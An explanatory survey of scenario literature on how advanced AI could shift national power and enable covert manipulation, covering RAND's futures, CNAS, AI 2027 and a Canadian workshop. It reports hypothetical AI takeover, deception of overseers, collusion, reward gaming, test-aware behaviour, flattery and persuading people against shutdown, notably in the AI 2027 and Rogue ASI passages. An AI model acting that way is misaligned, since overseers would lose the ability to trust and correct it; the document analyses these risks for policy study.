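# How advanced AI could shift national power and enable covert manipulation of societies

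## What is the claim about AI, national power and hidden influence?

Since about 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have debated two claims about how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could affect international politics. The first is that AI could change which states are strong, because a country with better AI might grow richer, arm itself better and invent faster than its rivals. The second is that someone could use AI to steer a whole population without its members noticing. Much of the debate uses scenarios, which describe what could happen if certain assumptions hold. Scenarios differ from forecasts, which predict what will happen or when and include a probability or date that others can check. A scenario has no probability unless its author gives one.

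### The two claims and the link between them

National power is a state's ability to get what it wants from others through wealth, military force, technology and influence. Few people doubt that AI will affect it, as railways and electricity did. The contested claim is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might pull so far ahead that no other country could catch up. AGI means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more cautious in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable, and that AGI would have to be cost-effective compared with other ways of doing the same job.

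The claim about hidden influence covers a wider range of actors. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote that authoritarian regimes, terrorist groups and organised crime could use AI to spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with national security leaders. One worry that came up was that authoritarian governments would manipulate information at scale to drive a population to war.

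The two claims are independent, since a state could double its growth rate with AI without deceiving anyone, and a hidden campaign could swing a referendum without changing the balance of power. Scenario writers connect them in both directions. CNAS treats influence as a source of power, listing control over the global information environment as one of five ways AGI could shift the contest between the United States and China, alongside economic growth, new military capabilities, AI systems that escape control, and political after-effects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described how power could bring influence in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, writing that authoritarians could use superintelligence both to conquer the world and to enforce total control at home.

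Much of this control would not be hidden, though. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) imagine a future in which automated surveillance lets rulers control information, identify dissidents and influence how groups behave. People living under such a system may know that it exists. The link to control over information in general is therefore easier to find in this literature than the link to unnoticed influence, and evidence for the first does not automatically support the second.

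### AGI, superintelligence and kinds of advantage

Definitions of AGI differ. Pavel and colleagues (2025) require the ability to perform any intellectual task that humans can. RAND Europe (2025) requires a system to match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. CNAS requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is looser still. One persistent weakness would disqualify a system under the strictest definition but hardly matter under the loosest, which is partly why a few experts say AGI has already arrived while others think it has not.

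The choice of wording affects policy. In RAND exercises, participants had to advise the US government during an AGI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Many writers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid progress that results from AI doing the research that improves AI.

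Two further terms describe what a country might gain by developing advanced AI early. A first-mover advantage is a benefit that goes to whoever gets a technology first and that followers cannot easily overcome. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals if it chose to. Britain had a first-mover advantage in the industrial revolution and used it to project power around the world, but it could not dictate terms to every other great power at once. The claim that a first-mover advantage would become a decisive one therefore needs a separate argument. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, sets out to model that transition, which its subtitle describes as "from temporary first-mover leads to economic dominance".

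### Persuasion, manipulation and covert steering

Suppose a town is about to vote on whether a supermarket chain may build on the market square. The chain delivers leaflets under its own name that promise lower prices and ninety jobs. This is persuasion, which is any attempt to change what people believe, want or do through communication, whether open or hidden. One of the chain's canvassers then tells an elderly resident that the corner shop will close whatever the result, knowing this is false. This is manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The resident still knows who is talking and what the canvasser wants. In covert steering, many people at once don't know who is influencing them or why. For example, the chain might secretly fund a "residents' association" whose leaflets half the town believes were written by neighbours.

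The fake association hides the *source* of the influence. The chain could instead hide its *intent*. It might offer a free recipe assistant under its own brand that keeps mentioning how little the stalls on the square have in stock. Users would know whose product it is but take it for a cooking aid. Or the chain could hide the *occurrence* by paying the local news app to push stories about traffic down the page for undecided voters. Those voters would receive no message to be suspicious of.

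Covert steering does not require lies, since the fake association may print only true statements. If a chatbot changes people's minds in what they know is a debate, that is evidence that open persuasion works, but it does not prove that anyone could steer millions of people who do not know a debate is going on.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described how an AI that improves itself might reach that position by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation,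 hacking, technological research and making money. To count as a superpower, each ability had to substantially exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined. The takeover story also had a covert phase, in which the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares, so hidden influence was part of the argument from early on, with the AI itself as the manipulator.

Critics disputed the inference that greater intelligence would bring greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the same guide quotes, pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than during human evolution, yet the earlier growth brought no spectacular gain in power. Bostrom compared a supercomputer's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

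Katja Grace (2014) had opened an online discussion of decisive advantage a week earlier with *Superintelligence 7*, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected there on grounds of scale. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would do ten trillion dollars' worth of work, still a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, the team would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano accepted that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

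Others in that discussion cited history. One participant wrote that Cortés and Pizarro each toppled an empire with a few hundred men, and another replied that the Spaniards were also helped by epidemics and large numbers of local allies. A recent strategy paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), also likens a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

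A separate line of work began with existing states and armies. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined narrow AI, which is built for single tasks, rather than superintelligence. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, an "enabler" that affects power through both armies and economies. How organisations use such a technology matters most. For example, Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships, but the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield and changed naval war.

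Horowitz then asked how fast military AI would spread. If it grew out of commercial products, many countries would get it and the first mover's advantage would shrink. If it depended on secret military research, or on computing power that only the richest countries could afford, powerful countries would become more powerful. The article leaves open which would happen, and much of the later debate over AGI is about the same question, with higher stakes.

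In RAND's 2023 paper, Pavel and colleagues combined the two lines of thought, discussing both how AI could raise or lower nations' power and how AI could itself become a geopolitical actor with its own motives. That December, RAND began a programme on the geopolitics of AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd justify the programme as a precaution. They call AI that matches or exceeds human abilities a technically credible possibility, and they think a government that rules it out could have no ideas for how to respond when it arrives.

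The security literature then grew quickly. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, described how a small lead could become decisive. RAND's 2025 report set out eight possible futures. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could make relations between nuclear powers steadier, while Miles Brundage argued that unbridled competition invites disaster. Horowitz returned to the subject in 2026 with an article on strategic stability, which he discusses in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast. Nobody Pruet and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 paper expressed confidence in predicting the outcome.

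### Capability, control and timing

These scenarios depend mainly on three kinds of assumption: what AI can do (*capability*), whom it obeys (*control*), and how fast it arrives and how long anyone's lead lasts (*timing*). Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines that differ on these assumptions. Believers in "dominance" expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in "extinction" largely agree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but they doubt that the builder could control it, so they expect humanity, including the builder, to die out or lose its future. Believers in "replacement" generally expect slower progress, with AI taking over much human work while states and economies remain recognisable.

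As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams. Given a goal, they plan, use software and carry out long sequences of steps. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. More than a billion people use AI. Full superintelligence remains hypothetical, and skill at mathematics or programming does not establish whether a system could disarm a nuclear rival or shift public opinion across a country.

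Assumptions about control are easy to miss because ordinary phrasing implies them. "China uses AGI to..." presupposes that the system does what China's government wants, that the government and not a company or a faction gives the orders, and that nobody has tampered with it. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to obtain training rewards, and they note that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Control also matters for covert influence, because whoever an AI assistant actually obeys can use it to influence the millions of people who trust it, and those people may be wrong about who that is.

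In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimated timelines have shortened quickly and that many now expect AGI within a decade. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if performance keeps improving with more data, larger models and more computing power.

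The speed of AI-driven research matters because militaries plan slowly. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then yield a century's worth of progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, so a fleet designed for the old pace of research could lose its deterrent value early.

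The date AGI arrives doesn't determine how long the first country's lead will last. A country that reaches AGI six months before its rival gains little if the rival can steal or copy the system in three months, or if six months is too short to build anything with it. The success of covert manipulation depends instead on how long a campaign can run before someone exposes it, and whether public opinion has shifted by then.

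## What futures have analysts described, and how did they arrive at them?

Assumptions about capability, control and timing can combine in many ways, so scenario writers have to choose a few combinations. Pavel and colleagues at RAND made the widest selection in July 2025, arranging eight futures in a grid. Other analysts started with a list of dangers, a series of stages or a month-by-month story, and these starting points help explain why they noticed different risks.

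### How RAND built its eight futures

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a technique that RAND analysts set out in 1993. Planners list the assumptions a plan or scenario depends on, ask which could fail, and choose signposts that would reveal a failure. For example, a plan to stay ahead in AI by restricting chip exports depends on the rival being unable to make equally good chips. A factory in the rival country making such chips would be a signpost.

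All eight futures assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. The team searched the academic literature, found little theory on the subject, and added statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They deliberately favoured extreme outcomes over likely ones, reasoning that even a small chance of disaster can be worth planning for. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

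They also held 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The interviewees saw an earlier set of futures, not the final eight. This set was sorted by whether humans managed to govern AGI, and included a "New Renaissance" under human control, a halt to development, and three failures in which power went to AI itself, to one country or alliance, or to non-state groups. The interviewers asked which outcome seemed most likely and which was preferable, but the published appendix gives only recurring themes, with no tally of answers. The interviews shaped the eight futures but did not measure how plausible experts find them.

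Many interviewees thought the outcome would depend heavily on how many actors had AGI. A world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern, while a world with many would put them in untrustworthy hands. Governments can also influence the number, for instance by controlling chip exports. Pavel and colleagues made this number their first axis, with either one leading developer or several. Their second axis is who gains power: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development halts. Combining the two positions on the first axis with the four on the second gives the eight futures.

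| Future | Who develops AGI | Who gains power | What the future depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States | The US keeps its technical lead, allies help to keep chips from rivals, and leading is worth more than following quickly |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China, neck and neck | US adversaries | AGI stays so expensive that only large states and firms can build it, and neither power can deny it to the other |
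| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Neither the US nor its adversaries | AGI is cheap to build and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | Several countries, until a treaty restricts them | Nobody | An accident comes early enough to prompt a treaty, and AGI is hard enough to build for the limits to work |
| The New '90s | The US, under government control | The United States | AI favours attackers, and the US can lead without much help from other countries |
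| Authoritarian Advantage | China in the lead | China | AGI suits authoritarian government better than democracy |
| The AGI Coup | A few rich companies | The AI systems | AI systems seek power, slip past human oversight and work together |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US in the lead | Nobody | China would rather risk war than fall behind for good, and control of a few key supplies can stop a rival's programme |

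Pavel and colleagues' grid lists Cold War 2 as a gain for America's adversaries, even though it ends in rough parity, because they measure every outcome against the balance before AGI, when the United States was ahead. They also considered a future in which both powers pull away from everyone else, but they included it among the futures where one of the two gains. Readers in other countries, such as Brazil or Nigeria, might have treated it as a separate category.

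The two futures that favour the United States depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the coalition future, neither side has an advantage, and spreading AGI widely helps society protect itself. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control. Rivals end up more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. The US government would thus have reason to release AGI widely or to restrict it depending on the balance between attack and defence, which it could monitor in advance.

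The halts are less final than the grid suggests. In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China sign a treaty, but both cheat and continue more slowly in secret. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears economic strangulation, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and may move against Taiwan, which dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. The scenario ends before war has stopped any country's AI programme. Pavel and colleagues add that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep trade ties, either of which might restrain it.

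The AGI Coup requires four things to go wrong, and the evidence gets weaker with each. Experiments have shown AI systems learning goals that their trainers did not intend. Research on "automation bias" shows that human overseers sometimes defer to a faulty machine. The evidence for secret cooperation between AI systems is limited to some early work on language models. The only support for the overthrow of governments is an analogy with military coups, and Pavel and colleagues do not attempt to explain how it would happen.

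### Power abroad and control at home

Authoritarian Advantage links foreign power to domestic control more closely than any other future in the set. In China, automated surveillance works partly by mapping people's relationships, and robots take over low-skilled work. China then offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and gains influence there. Meanwhile, the United States is preoccupied with disinformation, unemployment and unrest. It turns to protectionism, which slows its economy and strains its alliances, and it loses influence abroad.

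China's strength in this scenario comes mostly from adoption. Pavel and colleagues classify the scenario as one with a single leading developer, but the lead they describe is in using AGI across commerce and society. A country could in principle have that lead with a system no better than its rival's.

The arguments for an authoritarian advantage vary in strength. The one about surveillance is the strongest, since Chinese systems already process billions of data points to track citizens, and AGI would extend that capability. The one about economic planning is more doubtful. During the Cold War, many Western thinkers wrongly feared that Soviet planning would outperform markets. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could overcome the old inefficiencies by processing far more information, and they point to Chinese experiments with AI in city planning, though these are a long way from running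 an economy.

In the "dictator's dilemma", subordinates tell an autocrat what he wants to hear, so he makes decisions based on bad information. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could solve this by being "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". This is the weakest part of the argument. In The AGI Coup they assume nearly the opposite, that AI systems pursue their own goals. Even without such goals, a model whose trainers reward pleasing answers might flatter a dictator as reliably as his subordinates do.

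In Pavel and colleagues' account, democracies adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation. That seems likely, though the same openness could expose a faulty system before it did much damage. They do not weigh that possibility here, and they assume that centralised control makes it easier to limit the harm from rapid adoption.

The story contains little covert manipulation. Citizens may well know that the state is watching them, and foreign governments accept Chinese technology openly. Officials with a map of everyone's relationships might be able to influence a group without its members noticing, which is closer to covert manipulation. The disinformation campaigns in the United States are also closer, but the story does not identify who runs them, how they do it, or whether Americans find out. The campaigns are one of several domestic problems, and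 the future described would be much the same if no foreign power were involved in them.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which presents two scenarios for global leadership in AI, also connects repression with national power. Anthropic warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and even to alter the balance between nations. The paper is partly advocacy, because Anthropic develops AI and uses the scenarios to argue that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China.

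Pavel and colleagues admit several limits. Their set of eight futures is not exhaustive, none of them is a prediction, and any of the assumptions could be false. They mainly interviewed experts in AI, so the futures may give too much weight to technical matters. Whatever those experts overlooked is probably missing from the futures.

### Five problems and four phases

Mitre and Predd, also at RAND, did without stories. In February 2025 they listed five problems that AGI would pose for national security, and Mitre took the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. The five problems are:

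- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a capability that could decide a conflict by itself, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
- Systemic shifts. AGI might change the terms of military competition, for example between forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones.
- Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of developing a dangerous weapon, although knowing how to build one is not the same as building it.
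- Artificial entities. An AI system might act independently in the world, with goals its designers did not intend, and resist attempts to switch it off.
- Instability. The race for AGI might itself lead to war, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI and they may be mistaken.

These problems could all arise together, whereas each RAND future excludes the others. Mitre offered them as a checklist for judging the next US National Defense Strategy. The list contains two theories of how a country gains from AGI. In one, it gains by being the first to get a wonder weapon, and in the other, by adapting best to systemic shifts. For the second theory, Mitre cites an earlier book by Horowitz, whose aircraft-carrier example illustrates the same point. None of the problems on the list concerns the manipulation of a population.

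In the video accompanying the testimony, Mitre urges the government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon and to plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Predd and colleagues also run RAND crisis exercises in which participants rehearse such emergencies.

*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 paper for CNAS, takes a third approach. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive, and then reasons from history and the present state of US-Chinese rivalry. CNAS calls the result "informed speculation".

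The CNAS report separates how AGI would change power from what governments would have to decide along the way. It explains both gains and losses of power through the five mechanisms listed earlier, which include influence over the global information environment and loss of control, and it discusses limits on each mechanism. For instance, a country could grow richer through AGI and still end up weaker if its own systems escaped control.

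The information mechanism includes open influence as well as covert steering, because a country could affect what people read if most of the world relied on its AI models. CNAS seems to have open influence partly in mind when it recommends that Washington limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy. Both measures concern systems that governments knowingly buy.

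To analyze the decisions, CNAS divides the future into four phases. First both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is close to achieving it, then only one has it, and finally both do. If AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot observe it, the phases could blur, and a government might not know which one it was in. That would complicate another of the recommendations, to rehearse a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. Intervening after China has succeeded is different from intervening before, and probably more dangerous.

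CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. This advice implies that the United States might still catch up, since such preparation would be pointless if China's advantage were immediately decisive. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is not guided by the goal of building it as Silicon Valley is, and may never be.

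### A story told month by month

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) produced the most detailed future of the group, *AI 2027*, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They started from the present and wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again, many times. They drew on research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends for their guesses. The first finished version ended in catastrophe, so they wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the second ending was harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome.

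The authors meant AI 2027 as a prediction, not a recommendation, so it is closer to a forecast than RAND's grid is. Its notes give median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2035, so the year in the title was not the authors' shared best guess.

The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026 its agents speed up its progress in algorithms by 50%, and in January 2027 a system called Agent-2 triples the pace. The next month China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can then run the system itself. By March, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed.

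This enormous workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because programming is just one part of research and the other parts become bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and the other half from greater computing power. If the first half speeds up fourfold and the second does not change, overall progress is (4 + 1) ÷ 2, or 2.5 times as fast as before, though they put it at roughly double. The intelligence explosion therefore takes several steps. In September, 300,000 copies of a better system, Agent-4, bring algorithmic progress to about 50 times its old pace.

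By August, China is two months behind. It has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for American companies together. OpenBrain's research is by then running at 25 times its normal pace, so two months of it amount to about four years of ordinary progress. Much of the story's claim about national power depends on this speedup turning a short lead into a large one.

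At the same time, OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4. The system's training rewards success at difficult tasks but rewards honesty only where the trainers can check the answers. It develops its own goals and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. Researchers catch it lying about the results of work that might have exposed it, and the news leaks, causing a public outcry. OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to revert to a weaker system. China is close behind, and the decision-makers would lose power by slowing down.

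In the race ending of *AI 2027*, development continues. The government spreads the AI through the military and the civil service, and the AI helps the country build robots quickly. Once the AI has enough robots, it kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the more hopeful slowdown ending, outside researchers join the project and return to models that reason in readable text, which lets them catch misalignment as it emerges. They build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials, leaving humanity dependent on the committee's goodwill. The committee uses its power largely for good and strikes a deal with China's superintelligence, which is misaligned but weaker. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander summarises the wider forecast, in which machines do most of the work in the economy by about 2029.

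The scenario introduces persuasion gradually. Agent-3 flatters its users. When someone asks about politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows that the user disagrees, in which case it takes the user's side. By July 2027, a tenth of Americans consider an AI "a close friend". In August, officials begin to worry that an AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can.

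Persuasion matters most in the race ending. According to the summary of AI 2027, the AI uses superhuman planning and persuasion to ensure that its rollout goes smoothly. It keeps citing the race with China as a reason for wider deployment. People who work against it lose credibility, and it gains enough influence over the government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. This steering is covert because the AI hides its intent from officials, who know they are dealing with an AI but believe it is a loyal adviser.

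AI 2027 adds that persuading the humans is not very difficult, because they wanted to deploy the AI anyway. The AI in this plot could therefore succeed without being able to change minds at will, as long as it could give good arguments for what its listeners already want and undermine a minority of critics. Experiments in which AI fails to shift firm beliefs would do little to refute this part of the story. But the story gives little reason to think that AI could persuade a whole population against its own wishes. When OpenBrain releases a public version of Agent-3 in July, 60% of Americans disapprove of the company and 25% approve, and its standing is still falling in August. The race continues anyway, because a few executives and officials make the decisions.

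### The Ottawa workshop

The organisers of a Canadian exercise explained more openly than the others how they chose which futures to include. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios they discussed, which came from a background paper sent to participants beforehand.

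The scenarios combine three variables. AI progress can follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People can either control the resulting systems or not. The leading developers can be many, two or one. Five times two times three gives 30 combinations, of which the workshop considered five, all set in 2030:

- AI Stall. Capabilities barely improve after 2026, but use of AI spreads. Leading powers pull further ahead of countries without AI, while the balance between the superpowers hardly changes.
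- Precarious Precipice. AI agents complete work that would take an expert hours or days, a level that the strongest models often reached in programming by late 2026. Countries that adopt AI quickly leapfrog those that do not.
- Hypercompetition. Two or more companies or states control a superintelligence each, and the result could be a stable stand-off or a catastrophic war.
- Hyperpower. A single company or state controls the only superintelligence and might impose a global tyranny.
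- Rogue ASI. Nobody can control the superintelligence, and humanity may not survive it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Cass-Beggs and da Mota focused on extreme futures because governments neglect them. In their view, even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan. They left out futures that stop at AGI because they expect AGI to be a brief stage on the way to superintelligence.

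Hypercompetition and Hyperpower are the scenarios most directly about national supremacy. Both assume that whoever controls a superintelligence is effectively all-powerful over anyone who does not, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota offer little argument for this. They also think it highly unlikely that humans could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included the two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control.

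Precarious Precipice does not depend on that premise, and it raises a problem that the race stories tend to leave out. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind, but one that adopts too much may come to depend on fragile systems, and its people may gradually lose their say in economic and political decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could keep to a sensible middle course without international agreement, because its competitors face the same pressures.

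Manipulation appears in the scenarios with the least and the most capable AI. In AI Stall, people use AI not much better than today's for manipulation, automated disinformation and deepfakes. In Rogue ASI, the system recruits human helpers through jobs, threats or persuasion, and behaves helpfully until it no longer needs them. It might also talk people out of shutting it down while they still could, which is one reason Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention much safer than an emergency response.

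### How the assumptions compare

| Source | Capability | Control | Timing | Covert steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | AGI that transforms the world | Holds in most futures and fails in The AGI Coup | No dates; leads range from none to more than a year | Mostly background disinformation in one future |
| Mitre | AGI at or above human level | May fail, which is one of the five problems | No date, but possibly within a few years | None |
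| CNAS | AGI at human level on many tasks | May fail, which is one of the five mechanisms | No dates; four phases that may blur | A possible part of influence over information |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence | Fails in one ending; a small committee has it in the other | Superintelligence around the end of 2027, with China months behind | The AI wins over officials, and its critics lose credibility |
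| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Five levels, from a stall to superintelligence | Varies by scenario; unlikely for superintelligence | 2030 | Misuse by people at one end, persuasion by the AI at the other |

Analysts who assume superintelligence describe the most lopsided outcomes. CNAS assumes AGI at roughly human level, so cost, adoption and the rival's response still matter, and getting there first decides much less of the outcome. Analysts therefore disagree about whether AI will bring dominance partly because they disagree about how capable it will be, and not only about how states compete.

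A government can use AI to covertly influence a foreign public only if it controls the AI. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI has escaped human control and influences officials for its own ends. That ending is therefore weak evidence that a government could run such a campaign, although it contains more covert influence than any other future described here.

None of these works describes a state secretly steering a foreign population in enough detail for the scenario to be tested. A testable account would have to identify who runs the campaign, how it reaches people, what those people would have believed without it and how long it stays hidden. The works describe chips, research speeds and military balances in far more detail.

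## Could AI make one country's economy outgrow the rest?

A country could dominate the others without attacking or deceiving anyone if its economy outgrew theirs for long enough. Growth is the first of the five mechanisms CNAS lists, and it supports the other four, since a richer country can afford more weapons and computing power. Whether AI could produce such a lead depends on how much it speeds up growth and whether rivals' growth would speed up too.

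### How AI could speed up growth

An economy produces more when it has more workers, more equipment or better technology. Adding workers is slow because a person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. AI that could do a worker's job would lift this limit. Once a company has trained such a system, it can run another copy for the cost of the computing power, so it could use its profits to add AI workers within a month.

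Some of the copies would do research, and the resulting technology would make everyone else more productive. This has begun on a small scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research, with examples from mathematics, protein science and AI itself.

Thinking is only part of production, however. A country that gained a million architects but no builders could design many more houses but would struggle to build them. This kind of growth would therefore require robots as well. If AI could design and operate robots, and those robots could build factories that make more robots, physical labour could also increase its own supply. Nobody has built a robot workforce that can reproduce itself, so this step is still hypothetical.

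If every step were in place, an economy could use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output. If this loop ran faster in one country than elsewhere, that country's share of the world economy would grow.

### How a growth gap changes shares of world output

Suppose a country produces a share *s* of world output, so everyone else produces 1 − *s*. If the country grows at a rate *g* each year and everyone else grows at *h*, the ratio of its output to theirs multiplies by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*) every year. The time *t* that the country needs to reach a target share *S* is then:

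*t* = ln[(*S*/(1 − *S*)) / (*s*/(1 − *s*))] / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)]

A country with 26% of world output produces 0.35 times as much as all other countries combined. It would produce half of world output once that ratio reached 1, which is 2.85 times its starting value. If the country grows 30% a year while the others grow 3%, the ratio rises by 26% a year and reaches 1 in about 4.5 years.

| Leader's growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
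|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 13 | 41 |
| 10% | 3% | 16 | 49 |
| 5% | 3% | 54 | 169 |
| 30% | 30% | never | never |

The starting share is close to the United States' share, and 3% is a normal growth rate for the world economy. The other growth rates are illustrative. China averaged about 10% a year in its boom decades, and no large economy has come near 30%.

The leading country's share of world output depends less on its own growth rate than on the gap between its rate and everyone else's. If it grows at 30% a year, it takes almost three times as long to reach half of world output when other countries grow at 20% as when they grow at 3%. The length of the gap matters too. If the leader grows at 30% against 3% for two years and the others then match it, its share rises from 26% to 36% and stays there. That would be a remarkable change in two years, but the rest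 of the world would still produce almost twice as much.

### Forethought's case that one country could outgrow the world

The formula assumes constant growth rates. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes growth that keeps accelerating because of the loop between output and labour. It illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so larger countries grow faster.

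For example, suppose one country has twice the output of another, and *k* is set so that the larger starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After eight years, the larger country has six times the output of the smaller. The equation gives the larger country infinite output after ten years, so no real economy could follow this path for long. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

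Even if growth accelerates, trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the rest of the world, with about 75% of output, could outgrow the United States. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else on its own. It considers this plausible for the United States because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to be applied to the ratio between US output and everyone else's, since eight times a 25% share would be 200%. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

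The leader would also need energy and materials that it may not have at home. For instance, no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought considers a scenario in which trade ends suddenly and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world economy would keep its share, and could recover quickly if its output was doubling every year. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a favourable deal.

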